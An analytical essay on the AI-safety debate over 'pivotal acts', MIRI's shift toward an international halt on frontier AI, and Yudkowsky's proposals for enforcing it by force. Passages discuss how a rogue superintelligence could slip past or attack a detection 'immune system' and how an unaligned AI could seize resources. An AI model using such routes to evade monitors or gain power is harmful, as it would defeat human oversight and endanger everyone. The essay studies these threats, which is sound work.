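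Yudkowsky was right that a global ban on rogue AI needs some way to deal with those who refuse to comply, but he didn't address how the number of people coerced depends on who imposes the ban. A country that installs emitters under its own laws has agreed to them, and its citizens can sue the operator. If twenty countries join a process, force is a question only for the countries that haven't joined, whereas a laboratory acting alone imposes its decision on everyone.

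Other readers tried to work out how the immune system would function. One, a career hardware and software engineer, believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on chemical explosives, so the network would resemble a missile system and a false alarm might fire a weapon into Russia or China. The engineer also sketched a design that would be hard to hack. A cluster of machines would inspect internet traffic and report to a supervising computer with no outside connection. Each machine could send only a fixed type of encrypted alert and a signal, a hundred times a second, to show that it was still running. A person would review every alert before anything fired.

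Another commenter thought the detector itself was the difficulty, and that its designers had four options:

- It is imprecise and quick to act, so it shuts down computers everywhere.
- It is imprecise and slow to act, so a rogue AI slips past.
- It is precise and never updated, so its designers must have got a very hard problem right once and for all.
- It is precise because they keep updating it, so a rogue AI can attack the people and systems that supply the updates.

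The engineer had already pointed out that the immune system could fail without being hacked, simply by missing a rogue AI. Neither of them was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behavior, so the immune system was a weak example of a safe outcome. One reader concluded that people should argue about specific outcomes. It is clear why a world in which nobody else has the hardware for AGI would be safe, and this reader knew of no distributed plan that was equally concrete. However, the concrete example of a pivotal act was melting the GPUs, which Yudkowsky had disowned.

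Bensinger also objected that processes are slow. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning to build one, and careful groups to be well behind careless ones already. Adding committees and partners would hold the careful groups back further. He said "safer" can mean less risk of harm from one's own actions or less risk overall. When American regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests might do, but the lack of tests did far more harm. A laboratory that waits for everybody's agreement might be safer only in the first sense.

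This is a serious problem for a process that starts after somebody has AGI. Critch wanted to start earlier, with demonstrations of weaker systems. Any resulting regulation would slow the careless projects too, and Bensinger said he strongly favored sane, non-adversarial ways to slow the whole field.

### Whether risk has to fall in one step

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, rejected the concept of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought that looking for a single decisive act led to unrealistic stories about the future and a mistaken idea of what AI labs should do. He argued that aligned AIs could greatly reduce the total risk through several contributions, even if none were decisive. They could shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. They could also use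 up what he called the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already fixed vulnerable software and taken the most profitable work, a hostile AI that arrives later has fewer opportunities to exploit.

Talk of pivotal acts can make people overlook how much several smaller measures can achieve together. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody builds an uncontrolled superintelligence. The chance of getting through five years is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If three separate measures each halve the yearly risk, it falls to 2.5%, and the chance of getting through five years rises to 0.975^5, or about 88%, though no single measure was pivotal. Over fifty years, however, the chance is 0.975^50, or only about 28%. Small measures are enough if people keep adding them, or if the extra time leads to something permanent.

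Whether they can keep adding them depends on how useful AI becomes before it turns dangerous. Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky had objected that people couldn't check such work. Christiano thought this was probably wrong, because in almost every field checking an answer is far easier than producing one. He also saw no reason for AIs to become superhuman at manipulating people before they became superhuman at research, particularly if developers trained them mainly for research.

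Checking may be harder in alignment than elsewhere, because a method can pass every test on a weak system and fail on a stronger one. Christiano agreed that developers can sell valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He also agreed that they must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he denied that earlier experiments would teach them nothing about how to do so.

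A commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post asking people to respect Yudkowsky's definition, wanted to drop the term altogether, calling it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Here the messy problem is reducing AI risk, and the tidy one is inventing microscopic machines that destroy GPUs, which may be much more difficult. The commenter compared AI to a nuclear power plant. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down, but engineers make reactors safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defense so that one failure doesn't lead to another, rather than by planning for heroes. The commenter also thought that developers would probably pursue parts of alignment for competitive reasons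 as AI grew more powerful, because aligned systems would perform better.

A defender answered that suspicion of heroic acts is a general rule about complex situations. If AGI were an exception, people who relied on the rule would have no warning and would die. The defender added that citing the small number of past pivotal acts doesn't help either, because AGI is new and its effects depend on facts about computer science and engineering. The defender thought gradual plans seemed more hopeful mainly because their supporters had not worked out the steps.

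The critic called this answer a caricature, because the claim had been that most safety comes from other kinds of intervention, and the critic had granted that heroism sometimes works. Even so, the answer succeeds against the argument from general experience, because layered defense works best when the layers fail independently. If three independent layers each stop 90% of accidents, only one accident in a thousand gets through. If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, one in ten gets through, and a superintelligence trying to get past them would look for such a shared weakness. But if AGI is too unusual for lessons from nuclear plants to settle the matter, that isn't evidence that a pivotal act would work.

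Bensinger had much the same argument with another critic under Critch's second post. The critic thought that people around MIRI expected abrupt change in every part of the problem, from a sudden jump in AI's abilities to a sudden rescue if humanity survived. The critic also suggested that people who expect almost certain doom may favor a reckless gamble that more hopeful people would reject. Bensinger denied that a pivotal act was a gamble of this kind, and compared it to a specific key for a specific lock. The critic gave a planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave a pivotal process the same chance.

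According to a second-hand report in a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), Christiano had recently said that he now thought a slow takeoff, by his own definition, was only 40% likely. A takeoff that is fast by that definition can still leave time for useful work along the way. But his alternative to pivotal acts needs time for many small improvements to accumulate, so a faster takeoff makes it less promising.

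### Who governs after the chips are gone

Since factories would replace melted GPUs, the microscopic machines might have to stay in the environment permanently. A skeptic on LessWrong expected people to design chips that fell outside the machines' definition of a GPU. Somebody would then have to revise the definition, decide whether a hospital could have an exemption, and decide when to end the ban. The skeptic concluded that a team capable of a real pivotal act would have to become a world government powered by AGI, which seemed very hard to do safely.

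Christiano reached a similar conclusion by considering the power a pivotal act would require. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming force and uses it to impose one limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The same force would let it impose any other policy it chose. Christiano thought states would rightly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence. He believed Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic such a plan was.

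Several readers predicted that the nearest government would arrest the team before the laboratory could act, and put its AGI to other uses. In one discussion, a supporter of a pivotal act imagined Demis Hassabis forming a closed team inside DeepMind or making an emergency pact with Singapore. A skeptic answered that a small country that had just destroyed a vast amount of other people's property would come under tremendous pressure, and that larger powers would be tempted to seize both the team and its AGI. One reply was that few countries would threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object it chose. That might work as deterrence, but it would make Singapore a new great power, which is what the critics feared.

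Johannes Mayer complained that people were confusing a pivotal act with using AGI to take over the world. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), he defined it as an act that takes humanity out of danger and into a position from which it can flourish. One of his examples was "Omniscient ML Researchers" (ML is machine learning), which he said had no "monolithic control structure". This could be true, because nobody would have to be forced to leave a fatal system unbuilt if every researcher knew exactly what it would do. Mayer was right about the definition, but the worry about world government concerns the acts that people have described in detail, and those work by taking away other people's ability to build AI, whether or not they consent.

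Another defender denied that the result would be global domination in any conventional sense, arguing that human rulers enforce bans with prisons and fear because they have no better methods. A powerful AI might make it impossible to build a dangerous successor, just as gravity makes it impossible to jump to the moon, and leave people free to use weaker AI to cure cancer. But somebody would still have to decide which AI is too dangerous to allow, and would have the power to change that decision. When Yudkowsky read about Critch's emitters, he asked whether anybody could be sure that the dictatorship running them would stay friendly to its citizens. The same question applies to his own proposal, and fewer institutions would be available to answer it.

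One reader told Yudkowsky that until their discussion he had not realized the plan had a significant political component. He was afraid that researchers might solve alignment by some miracle and that the plan would then fail because nobody had worked on the political problem, which might even be the easier of the two. Somebody would have had to work out beforehand who would authorize the act, what the team would tell governments the next morning, and how the team would give up its power. Even without competitors, people inside the winning project may have their own reasons to hurry on to a stronger AI, and no rival or regulator would be left to slow them down.

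### If the danger is as great as they fear

Yudkowsky believes that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, that AI becomes lethal at about the moment it becomes really useful, and that companies won't hold back by choice. If he is right, Christiano's gradual reduction of risk looks much weaker, because it needs useful AI to arrive before lethal AI. The comparison with nuclear plants also loses most of its relevance.

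Critch's objection about intentions becomes stronger if an attempt to align a powerful AI will probably fail. A laboratory that plans a pivotal act is then planning something that will probably kill everyone, and its rivals have good reason to panic. Proponents can still argue that the risk is worth taking if every other course is worse.

The objection about world government is correct as a prediction that states would resist, though perhaps not as a moral argument. Somebody who expects extinction might reasonably accept rule by a laboratory to avoid it. But governments that don't expect extinction would try to stop the laboratory, and those that do would want to control the AGI themselves. The laboratory would therefore have to defeat states as well as competing companies, which would require an even more powerful AI that is harder to align.

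The political alternative can be better than a pivotal act even if it is unlikely to work. Suppose a careful project has a 30% chance of building a powerful AI first, a 5% chance of aligning it, and a 50% chance of then carrying out the act successfully. Its overall chance of success is less than 1%. Suppose also that governments have a 5% chance of imposing a lasting ban, and that researchers given decades have a 30% chance of solving alignment. The overall chance is then 1.5%. These numbers are made up and both results are bleak, but someone who is nearly certain that a rushed attempt at alignment will fail needs only a small chance of political success to prefer a ban.

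Christiano made this comparison without the arithmetic. He agreed that keeping everyone from building powerful AI was a difficult policy problem, and that countries have often failed to cooperate even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. COVID had lowered his confidence that humanity would respond well. But he still thought a political success was much more probable than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival. He argued that preferring a pivotal act by an AI lab to a political solution would require extreme confidence about the details of the policy situation. He thought someone who knew far more about government than he did might have grounds for that confidence, but he didn't think Yudkowsky had that knowledge.

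## Why the proponents turned from a laboratory to governments

In June 2022, when Christiano argued that Yudkowsky knew too little about government to dismiss it, MIRI still had more hope in aligned AI than in governments. Nine months later, Yudkowsky was asking governments to shut down the AI industry. The documents he and MIRI published show fairly closely when the change happened, and MIRI gave its reasons in one of them.

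### Waiting for a miracle

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions about AGI in a chat room from an invited, mostly anonymous group. MIRI published the transcript that November. One participant asked whether his outlook was grim mainly for technical or social reasons, and he said technical. He thought that even in a vastly better social situation, a few cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. He thought a few major governments could not stop it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

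The participant replied that this sounded like a coordination failure, since the danger would disappear if all of humanity agreed not to build AGI. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in computing and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. By 2026 he was asking for something fairly similar. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he summarized MIRI's draft treaty as collecting the expensive chips that train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centers, under international supervision.

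Someone else in the chat suggested making the public so afraid of AGI research that every project became difficult. Yudkowsky asked what good a delay of three months or two years would do if everyone died at the end of it. He expected the fear to produce demands for a government project, which he considered "much more hopeless" than DeepMind. The participant pointed out that public hostility had slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that it had blocked the good uses along with the bad and driven the science into other countries. He could easily imagine officials deciding their own country had to build AGI first.

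His practical suggestions were for laboratories. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep their discoveries secret without losing pay or promotions, because every published result shortened the time left before AGI. He thought national security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code was as bad as a full nuclear launch. But he asked people to talk to him at length before approaching those officials, because he wasn't sure anyone should attract their attention.

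He still believed that an aligned AGI able to build molecular machinery would be "enough force to save the world", but he didn't believe anybody would align one in the two years the leader would have. So by 2021 he already expected the pivotal act to fail, and he advised people to prepare for a miracle, by which he meant his picture of the situation turning out to be wrong in some way.

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was an April Fool's joke, but almost all of the essay was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarized the essay as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan; people should maximize the log odds of survival; and the way to do so is to think of the work as dying with dignity. The reply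 accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument and rejected the third as depressing.

The second claim matters most for what came later. The log odds of an event with probability *p* are the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from a third to a half, so the gain in log odds is about the same. A person who measures progress this way can justify working hard on a plan that will almost certainly fail, as long as the work slightly raises the chance of success.

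That June, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that the world couldn't just decide not to build AGI, because restraint by the large actors would only delay it. But the same essay contains half of the later case for a halt. He wrote that he wasn't calling any of the difficulties of alignment impossible for human scientists who had 100 years and unlimited retries. As an illustration, he pointed out that researchers spent decades building neural networks with S-shaped functions called sigmoids before they discovered and adopted the ReLU, a much simpler function that works better in most networks (it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone). He thought alignment might have similarly simple solutions that nobody would find in time.

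If researchers lack time, a political measure that reliably gave them decades would be worth more than most technical proposals. It would not let them retry after a failure, because the first dangerous system would still have to work, whenever somebody built it. But in 2022, Yudkowsky didn't think any political measure could give them even the time.

### The essay in *TIME*

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *TIME* published Yudkowsky's response on 29 March. He later said the editors gave him one day to write it.

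He thought the six-month pause would be better than nothing and respected the people who had signed the letter, but he refused to sign because its demands were too weak. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to GPT-4. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long, or more than 30 years.

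The letter appealed mainly to laboratories, though it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause quickly. Yudkowsky no longer looked to laboratories. He wrote that OpenAI planned to have some future AI do its alignment homework and that DeepMind had no plan. He added that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on if they quit. He called this a collective action problem, in which each person does what seems sensible alone and everyone ends up worse off, and he asked the rest of humanity to solve it.

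His central demand was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. He wanted it to be indefinite because no one had a plan that could be completed during a pause of fixed length, and worldwide because a single gap would defeat it.

He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the policy began in the United States, he wrote, China would have to see that the Americans weren't seeking an advantage. An exemption for the Pentagon would make that very hard to believe, and it would also leave a dangerous project running.

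If he had been completely free to write the law, he might have made one exception, for AI systems trained only on biology and biotechnology problems, without internet text, and never to the point where they began to talk or plan. He said he would drop this exception at once if it complicated matters. Such systems resemble the limited AI that MIRI had hoped to use for a pivotal act, but they were meant for ordinary research, and nobody would have had to trust them with the fate of the world.

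The essay also called for governments to shut down all the large GPU clusters, the computer farms used to train the most powerful AIs, which goes further than stopping the training. A company that obeys a moratorium but keeps its cluster running can start training again within days of a change of government or a decision to resume. If the cluster has been shut down, the company has to rebuild it first, which gives others time to notice.

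Next, Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay proposed a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, which governments would lower over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. The pause letter had tied its limit to GPT-4. A fixed limit may work for six months, but it permits increasingly dangerous systems as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky had used this trend in *AGI Ruin* to argue that restraint would fail, and the falling ceiling was his response to it.

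Governments would have to make immediate multinational agreements to stop companies from moving the forbidden work abroad. They would also have to track every GPU sold, which makes the other clauses enforceable. Training runs take place inside buildings, and inspectors who don't know where the chips are won't know which buildings to visit. Sales records show who has bought enough chips to break the rules.

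Yudkowsky wrote that, as a last resort, governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, a clause that started a separate dispute. He gave no figures for any of his demands. He didn't define a large training run, say what the first ceiling should be or how fast it should fall, or name the body that would keep the records. MIRI took up those questions in a draft agreement two and a half years later.

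He didn't think governments would do it. In a note he added on 31 March, he said he had spent the previous twenty years trying to create other options, because he didn't expect this last resort to be available when it was needed. "I expect that we all die," he wrote. But he thought that if a lot of people decided one day that they didn't want to die, a coalition of nuclear powers could do what he had described.

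### MIRI changes its work

MIRI reorganized around the same goal during 2023 and explained why in January 2024. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) listed three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad public, and research. MIRI now expected to prioritize policy and communication over research. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in October 2023, wrote the update.

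MIRI had changed direction before. Its founders set it up to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a large new research program, which Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed". MIRI was therefore already looking for another plan before ChatGPT existed.

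Bourgon wrote that, until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution" to the spread of AGI, because the obstacles to a global agreement were so obvious. He said MIRI now had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It also had more hope in persuasion. Yudkowsky's essay had been *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, had warned of the danger in public. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had opened a U.S. Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom.

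This is good evidence that influential people had become willing to discuss extinction, but much weaker evidence that they would prohibit a profitable technology. MIRI did not claim that they would. It wrote in the update that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. In case the political will for a moratorium was lacking, MIRI proposed an "off switch", the laws and technical controls that would let governments shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

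Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was still what the institute did best in the medium to long term. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from influencing decision-makers in the laboratories than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

One outside objection was that MIRI had given up on alignment too soon. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack on the problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. A field can look hopeless until somebody drops a bad assumption. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The objection is right that the search had covered little, but a breakthrough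 would help only if it came before superintelligence. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

That spring, MIRI explained the change in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), saying it was increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about governments. In May, it described how it planned to persuade them in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024). Its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide. It wanted to reach policymakers, the general public, and advisers who think carefully about risk, especially those with experience in national security. In 2021, Yudkowsky had been unsure that anyone should attract such people's attention.

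MIRI's communications strategy also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's old fear that an alarmed public would demand a government AGI. MIRI feared that political bargaining would weaken any law until it was ineffective. It thought policymakers would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Officials who understood this would have no reason to want to build one first. MIRI was blunt partly because officials who understood only that AI was extremely powerful might want it very much, which could start the race that Yudkowsky had predicted.

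The strategy mentioned plans for a short book for general readers, which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that governments gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several treaty powers can monitor it. Since nobody knows how much computing power is safe, they would set a low limit, making it illegal to keep more than about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without supervision. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques.

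The *TIME* essay proposed capping the computation used in training, whereas the book would limit the hardware a person may own without supervision, so that inspectors could act before a forbidden run began. The book's ban on publishing aims to slow the improvement in algorithms itself, rather than only lowering the cap to compensate for it. The ban would also require governments to control what scientists tell one another, which is far more intrusive than keeping a register of chips.

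Soares was still making the same case in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), he put the probability that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%, but denied that extinction was inevitable. He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialized systems, such as those for cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

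### Which premises changed

Like the case for a pivotal act, the case for a halt rests on the assumptions that several projects would become dangerous at about the same time and that voluntary restraint wouldn't hold all of them back. If one country were decades ahead, it could solve the problem with a domestic law, and if voluntary restraint worked, the pause letter might have been enough.

Yudkowsky and MIRI also kept the conclusion that somebody must stop every other project, but dropped the exemption that a pivotal act gives to the careful project that carries it out. A halt applies to everyone, however careful, including the states that enforce it. A laboratory therefore no longer has to race to the edge of superintelligence to stop others from doing the same, which was one of the worst features of the older plan.

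The proponents gave up hope that a careful project could align even a limited AI in time. They could still think a limited AI would be easier to align than a general one, because even a much easier problem might be too hard to solve in the few months or years available. By January 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further and believed that people of present-day intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds as software, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. The plan therefore still has a place for the fifty fast-running researchers from the old example of a pivotal act, but ordinary science would have to produce them under the protection of a halt.

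The premise that only a dangerously capable AI could stop the other projects had to be revised but not dropped. Yudkowsky had already granted, to Ngo and in *AGI Ruin*, that strict enough government action could stop them without AI. The premise therefore depended partly on his belief that governments would not act, and in 2023 he weakened that belief from "never" to "probably not".

His view of what governments would have to do changed less. In the 2021 chat, a political remedy had seemed hopeless to him because major governments weren't willing to start nuclear wars. The *TIME* essay asked governments to accept some risk of one.

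### Despair, an opening, or the same act

The change may have come from despair about alignment. Yudkowsky's remark about his twenty years supports this reading, since he describes his own proposal as the last resort. In the discussion of MIRI's strategy update, one defender wrote that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if they did not assume that nobody would solve alignment in time.

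The timing does not fit this reading well. Yudkowsky was already close to hopeless about alignment in September 2021, but he responded by waiting for a miracle and advising DeepMind on secrecy. Something else must have happened by March 2023 to make governments look more promising, or at least worth asking.

MIRI also cites a political opening, which fits the dates better. In the *TIME* essay, Yudkowsky described a "tiny flash of hope" in friends' reports that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. But most of the evidence MIRI cited came after the essay, and some of it was the reaction to the essay. The opening is therefore a better explanation for MIRI's reorganization than for Yudkowsky's essay, particularly as he said he didn't expect success.

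His view of politicians later improved. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he described telling the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centers that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a restriction on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He thought his words might have had some effect, and concluded that politicians are sometimes "a lot more sensible" than angry libertarian literature had led him to believe decades earlier. He came close to conceding what a critic of pivotal acts had suspected in 2022, that the founders' pessimism about governments came partly from their libertarian background. But this was a single episode involving a proposal, not a law, and it can't explain a decision he had made three years before.

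The remaining possibility is that the proponents still wanted the same act, but carried out by states instead of a laboratory. The two plans are very similar, since microscopic machines that melt every GPU and inspectors who shut down every large cluster would both disable computing hardware even if its owners objected. The strategy update also described a new "megaproject" aimed at ending the acute risk period, which had been the purpose of a pivotal act.

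But moving the act from a laboratory to governments changes it considerably. Governments can announce a ban in advance, so that people know how to avoid its penalties, whereas a laboratory would have to act without warning. Courts and voters can challenge the officials who enforce the ban. A halt doesn't require an AI that could take over the world, or leave anyone with one afterwards. It is also easier to undo, which protects people if the proponents are wrong about the danger but exposes them if the proponents are right. This reading also describes only what stayed the same, so the reason for the move has to come from one of the other two readings.

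Despair about laboratories and new opportunity with governments could both have contributed to the turn, because the choice depended only on which remedy looked less hopeless. Suppose that in 2021 somebody gave a laboratory's pivotal act a 1% chance of saving the world and a government ban 0.5%. The ban would become the better choice if the first estimate fell to 0.3%, even with governments no more willing than before, or if the second rose to 2%, without any new despair about laboratories. The ban would still probably fail in either case, but someone who measures progress by the log odds of survival, as Yudkowsky had recommended in 2022, would campaign for it anyway.

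In March 2023, Yudkowsky seems to have turned to governments more out of despair than because he saw a political opening. He called the ban a last resort, predicted that it would fail, and had seen only a small sign of public good sense to suggest otherwise. MIRI's decision to put policy first depended more on the opening, since despair of research would not by itself have given it a particular reason to hire writers and court national security advisers. By the time it published the current version of *The Problem*, MIRI was saying that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert catastrophe, which is more hopeful than anything in the 2021 chat.

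Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted, because neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI published estimates for the two remedies before and after the change. Yudkowsky also never named the easier pivotal act he told Ngo he had in mind, so nobody else can say whether he found a flaw in it or ran out of time to attempt it.

It is also unclear whether governments became more receptive or had always been more receptive than MIRI supposed. MIRI believes that ChatGPT and the warnings that followed changed what policymakers were willing to consider. But by its own account, MIRI had spent its time until 2023 on alignment research and talking to technical audiences, so it had seldom tested its low opinion of non-technical ones.

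## The dispute over military enforcement

A coalition that wants to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence must decide how to respond to a government that ignores the ban. In the *TIME* essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, the others should fear a war with that country less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state openly that avoiding extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

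A reporter soon asked about the essay at a White House press briefing. Futurism summarized Yudkowsky's solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", which went further than anything he had written. Many of the loudest critics online described the essay as a call for violence, and some claimed he wanted to launch nuclear weapons at countries that refused to sign. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he complains that people still quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he never used, and that others say he wanted to nuke them.

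### What he proposed

Yudkowsky was writing about governments using force to defend a ban they have announced, not private citizens attacking anybody. He says that his sentence about the airstrike makes this clear even out of context, if quoted accurately. The word "rogue" still misled at least one sympathetic reader, who took a rogue data center to be the work of a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Another reader pointed out that unless such a group operates from a ship in international waters, its data center is on some country's territory, and bombing it is an attack on that country.

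He was also writing about conventional weapons, and explained in a follow-up soon after the essay that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. If a nuclear-armed country built a forbidden data center and threatened nuclear retaliation, he thought the coalition should destroy the data center anyway with conventional explosives, accepting the risk that the country would carry out its threat. He still supports the taboo on first use, which he considers one of the great achievements since 1945.

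His critics were wrong about who would fire first, but they had some reason to be alarmed. A full nuclear exchange could kill billions of people, whoever started it, and his clarification doesn't change the fact that he ranked preventing one below preventing extinction by AI.

A threat to strike also differs from a strike, because no strike happens if every government believes the threat and nobody builds the data center. One defender of the essay compared this to a bank with armed guards, which would much rather have no robbery than shoot the robbers. Another found it plausible that smaller countries would give way once the major powers had agreed, and expected the coalition to try diplomacy and then sanctions before any attack.

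The hardest part of the proposal to defend is that it covers countries that never signed. Most international agreements bind only those who sign them, as Yudkowsky conceded in the follow-up, so the proposal goes further than the treaty with teeth that some defenders described. He also agreed that an alliance would be doing something extraordinary if it declared that it would strike an outsider. But he thought the plan would be impossible otherwise, because a single government could defeat it by staying out.

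He cited the precedent of Osirak, the unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. He argued that without the raid Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Historians disagree about this, and some think the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret program. Israel also destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Neither raid started a war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so the raids don't show how a nuclear-armed country would respond.

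### The argument from deterrence

Yudkowsky's reasons for making the threat are spread over the essay, the follow-up and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. In order, they are:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies, including the people of the countries that could have prevented it.
2. Some government may not believe this, and may try to build one despite the ban.
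3. Diplomacy and sanctions may not stop that government in time.
4. A conventional strike can destroy its data center before the dangerous AI exists.
5. A government that is sure the strike will come has little reason to build the data center.
6. It will be sure only if the coalition has said so plainly beforehand, and has made clear that a threat of nuclear retaliation won't change its mind.

So the coalition should announce that it will destroy any such data center, and mean it.

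Most of the dispute about AI concerns the first premise, but the last two premises are claims about diplomacy and can be judged separately. Yudkowsky thinks wars often begin because one side fails to predict when the other will fight. He mentions a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings himself and mistook them for a sign of weakness. He thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about Kuwait in 1990.

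His example of a plain warning concerns North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats say that this terrified the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it, and he doesn't think fear of nuclear retaliation is a good enough reason to let it go ahead.

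In the follow-up, Yudkowsky imagined that the United States, Britain and China had come to believe that a large Russian GPU cluster might kill everyone. He argued that they should tell Russia exactly what they would do, even if they were mistaken about the danger, because Russia might otherwise build the cluster expecting them to back down. This is sound advice for governments that already hold the belief, but if they are mistaken and neither side backs down, a nuclear war could begin over a harmless cluster.

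Yudkowsky points to nuclear weapons as evidence that a ban can work without a world tyranny. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, but they cooperated on rules that slowed the spread of the bomb for decades. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people had expected that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from acquiring it.

The nuclear comparison supports Yudkowsky's claim that rivals can cooperate out of fear, but it is weaker evidence for his threat of force. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left, and tested its first bomb in 2006. No country bombed any of the four to stop them. The treaty survived these failures because a few more nuclear powers made the world more dangerous without ending it. If Yudkowsky is right, a halt on superintelligence can't survive even one failure, so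 its members would have to be much more willing to use force than the treaty's members have been.

### When a strike would be worth the risk

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the whole question depended on the probability of extinction. Nearly everyone would agree that the proposals were deranged if the risk was about 1%, the commenter argued, but everybody would become a "Butlerian Jihadist" if it was 50% or more. The term refers to the holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

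A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this is right. Suppose that extinction would kill 8 billion people and a nuclear war 2 billion, that a strike would certainly end the danger from the data center, and that nothing else matters. The expected deaths from leaving the data center alone are 8 billion times the probability that it causes extinction. The expected deaths from striking it are 2 billion times the probability that the strike starts a nuclear war. The table shows which choice has fewer expected deaths.

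| Chance that the data center causes extinction | Expected deaths if nobody strikes | If a strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war (20 million expected deaths) | 5% chance (100 million) | 20% chance (400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | Leave it | Leave it | Leave it |
| 1% | 80 million | Strike | Leave it | Leave it |
| 10% | 800 million | Strike | Strike | Strike |
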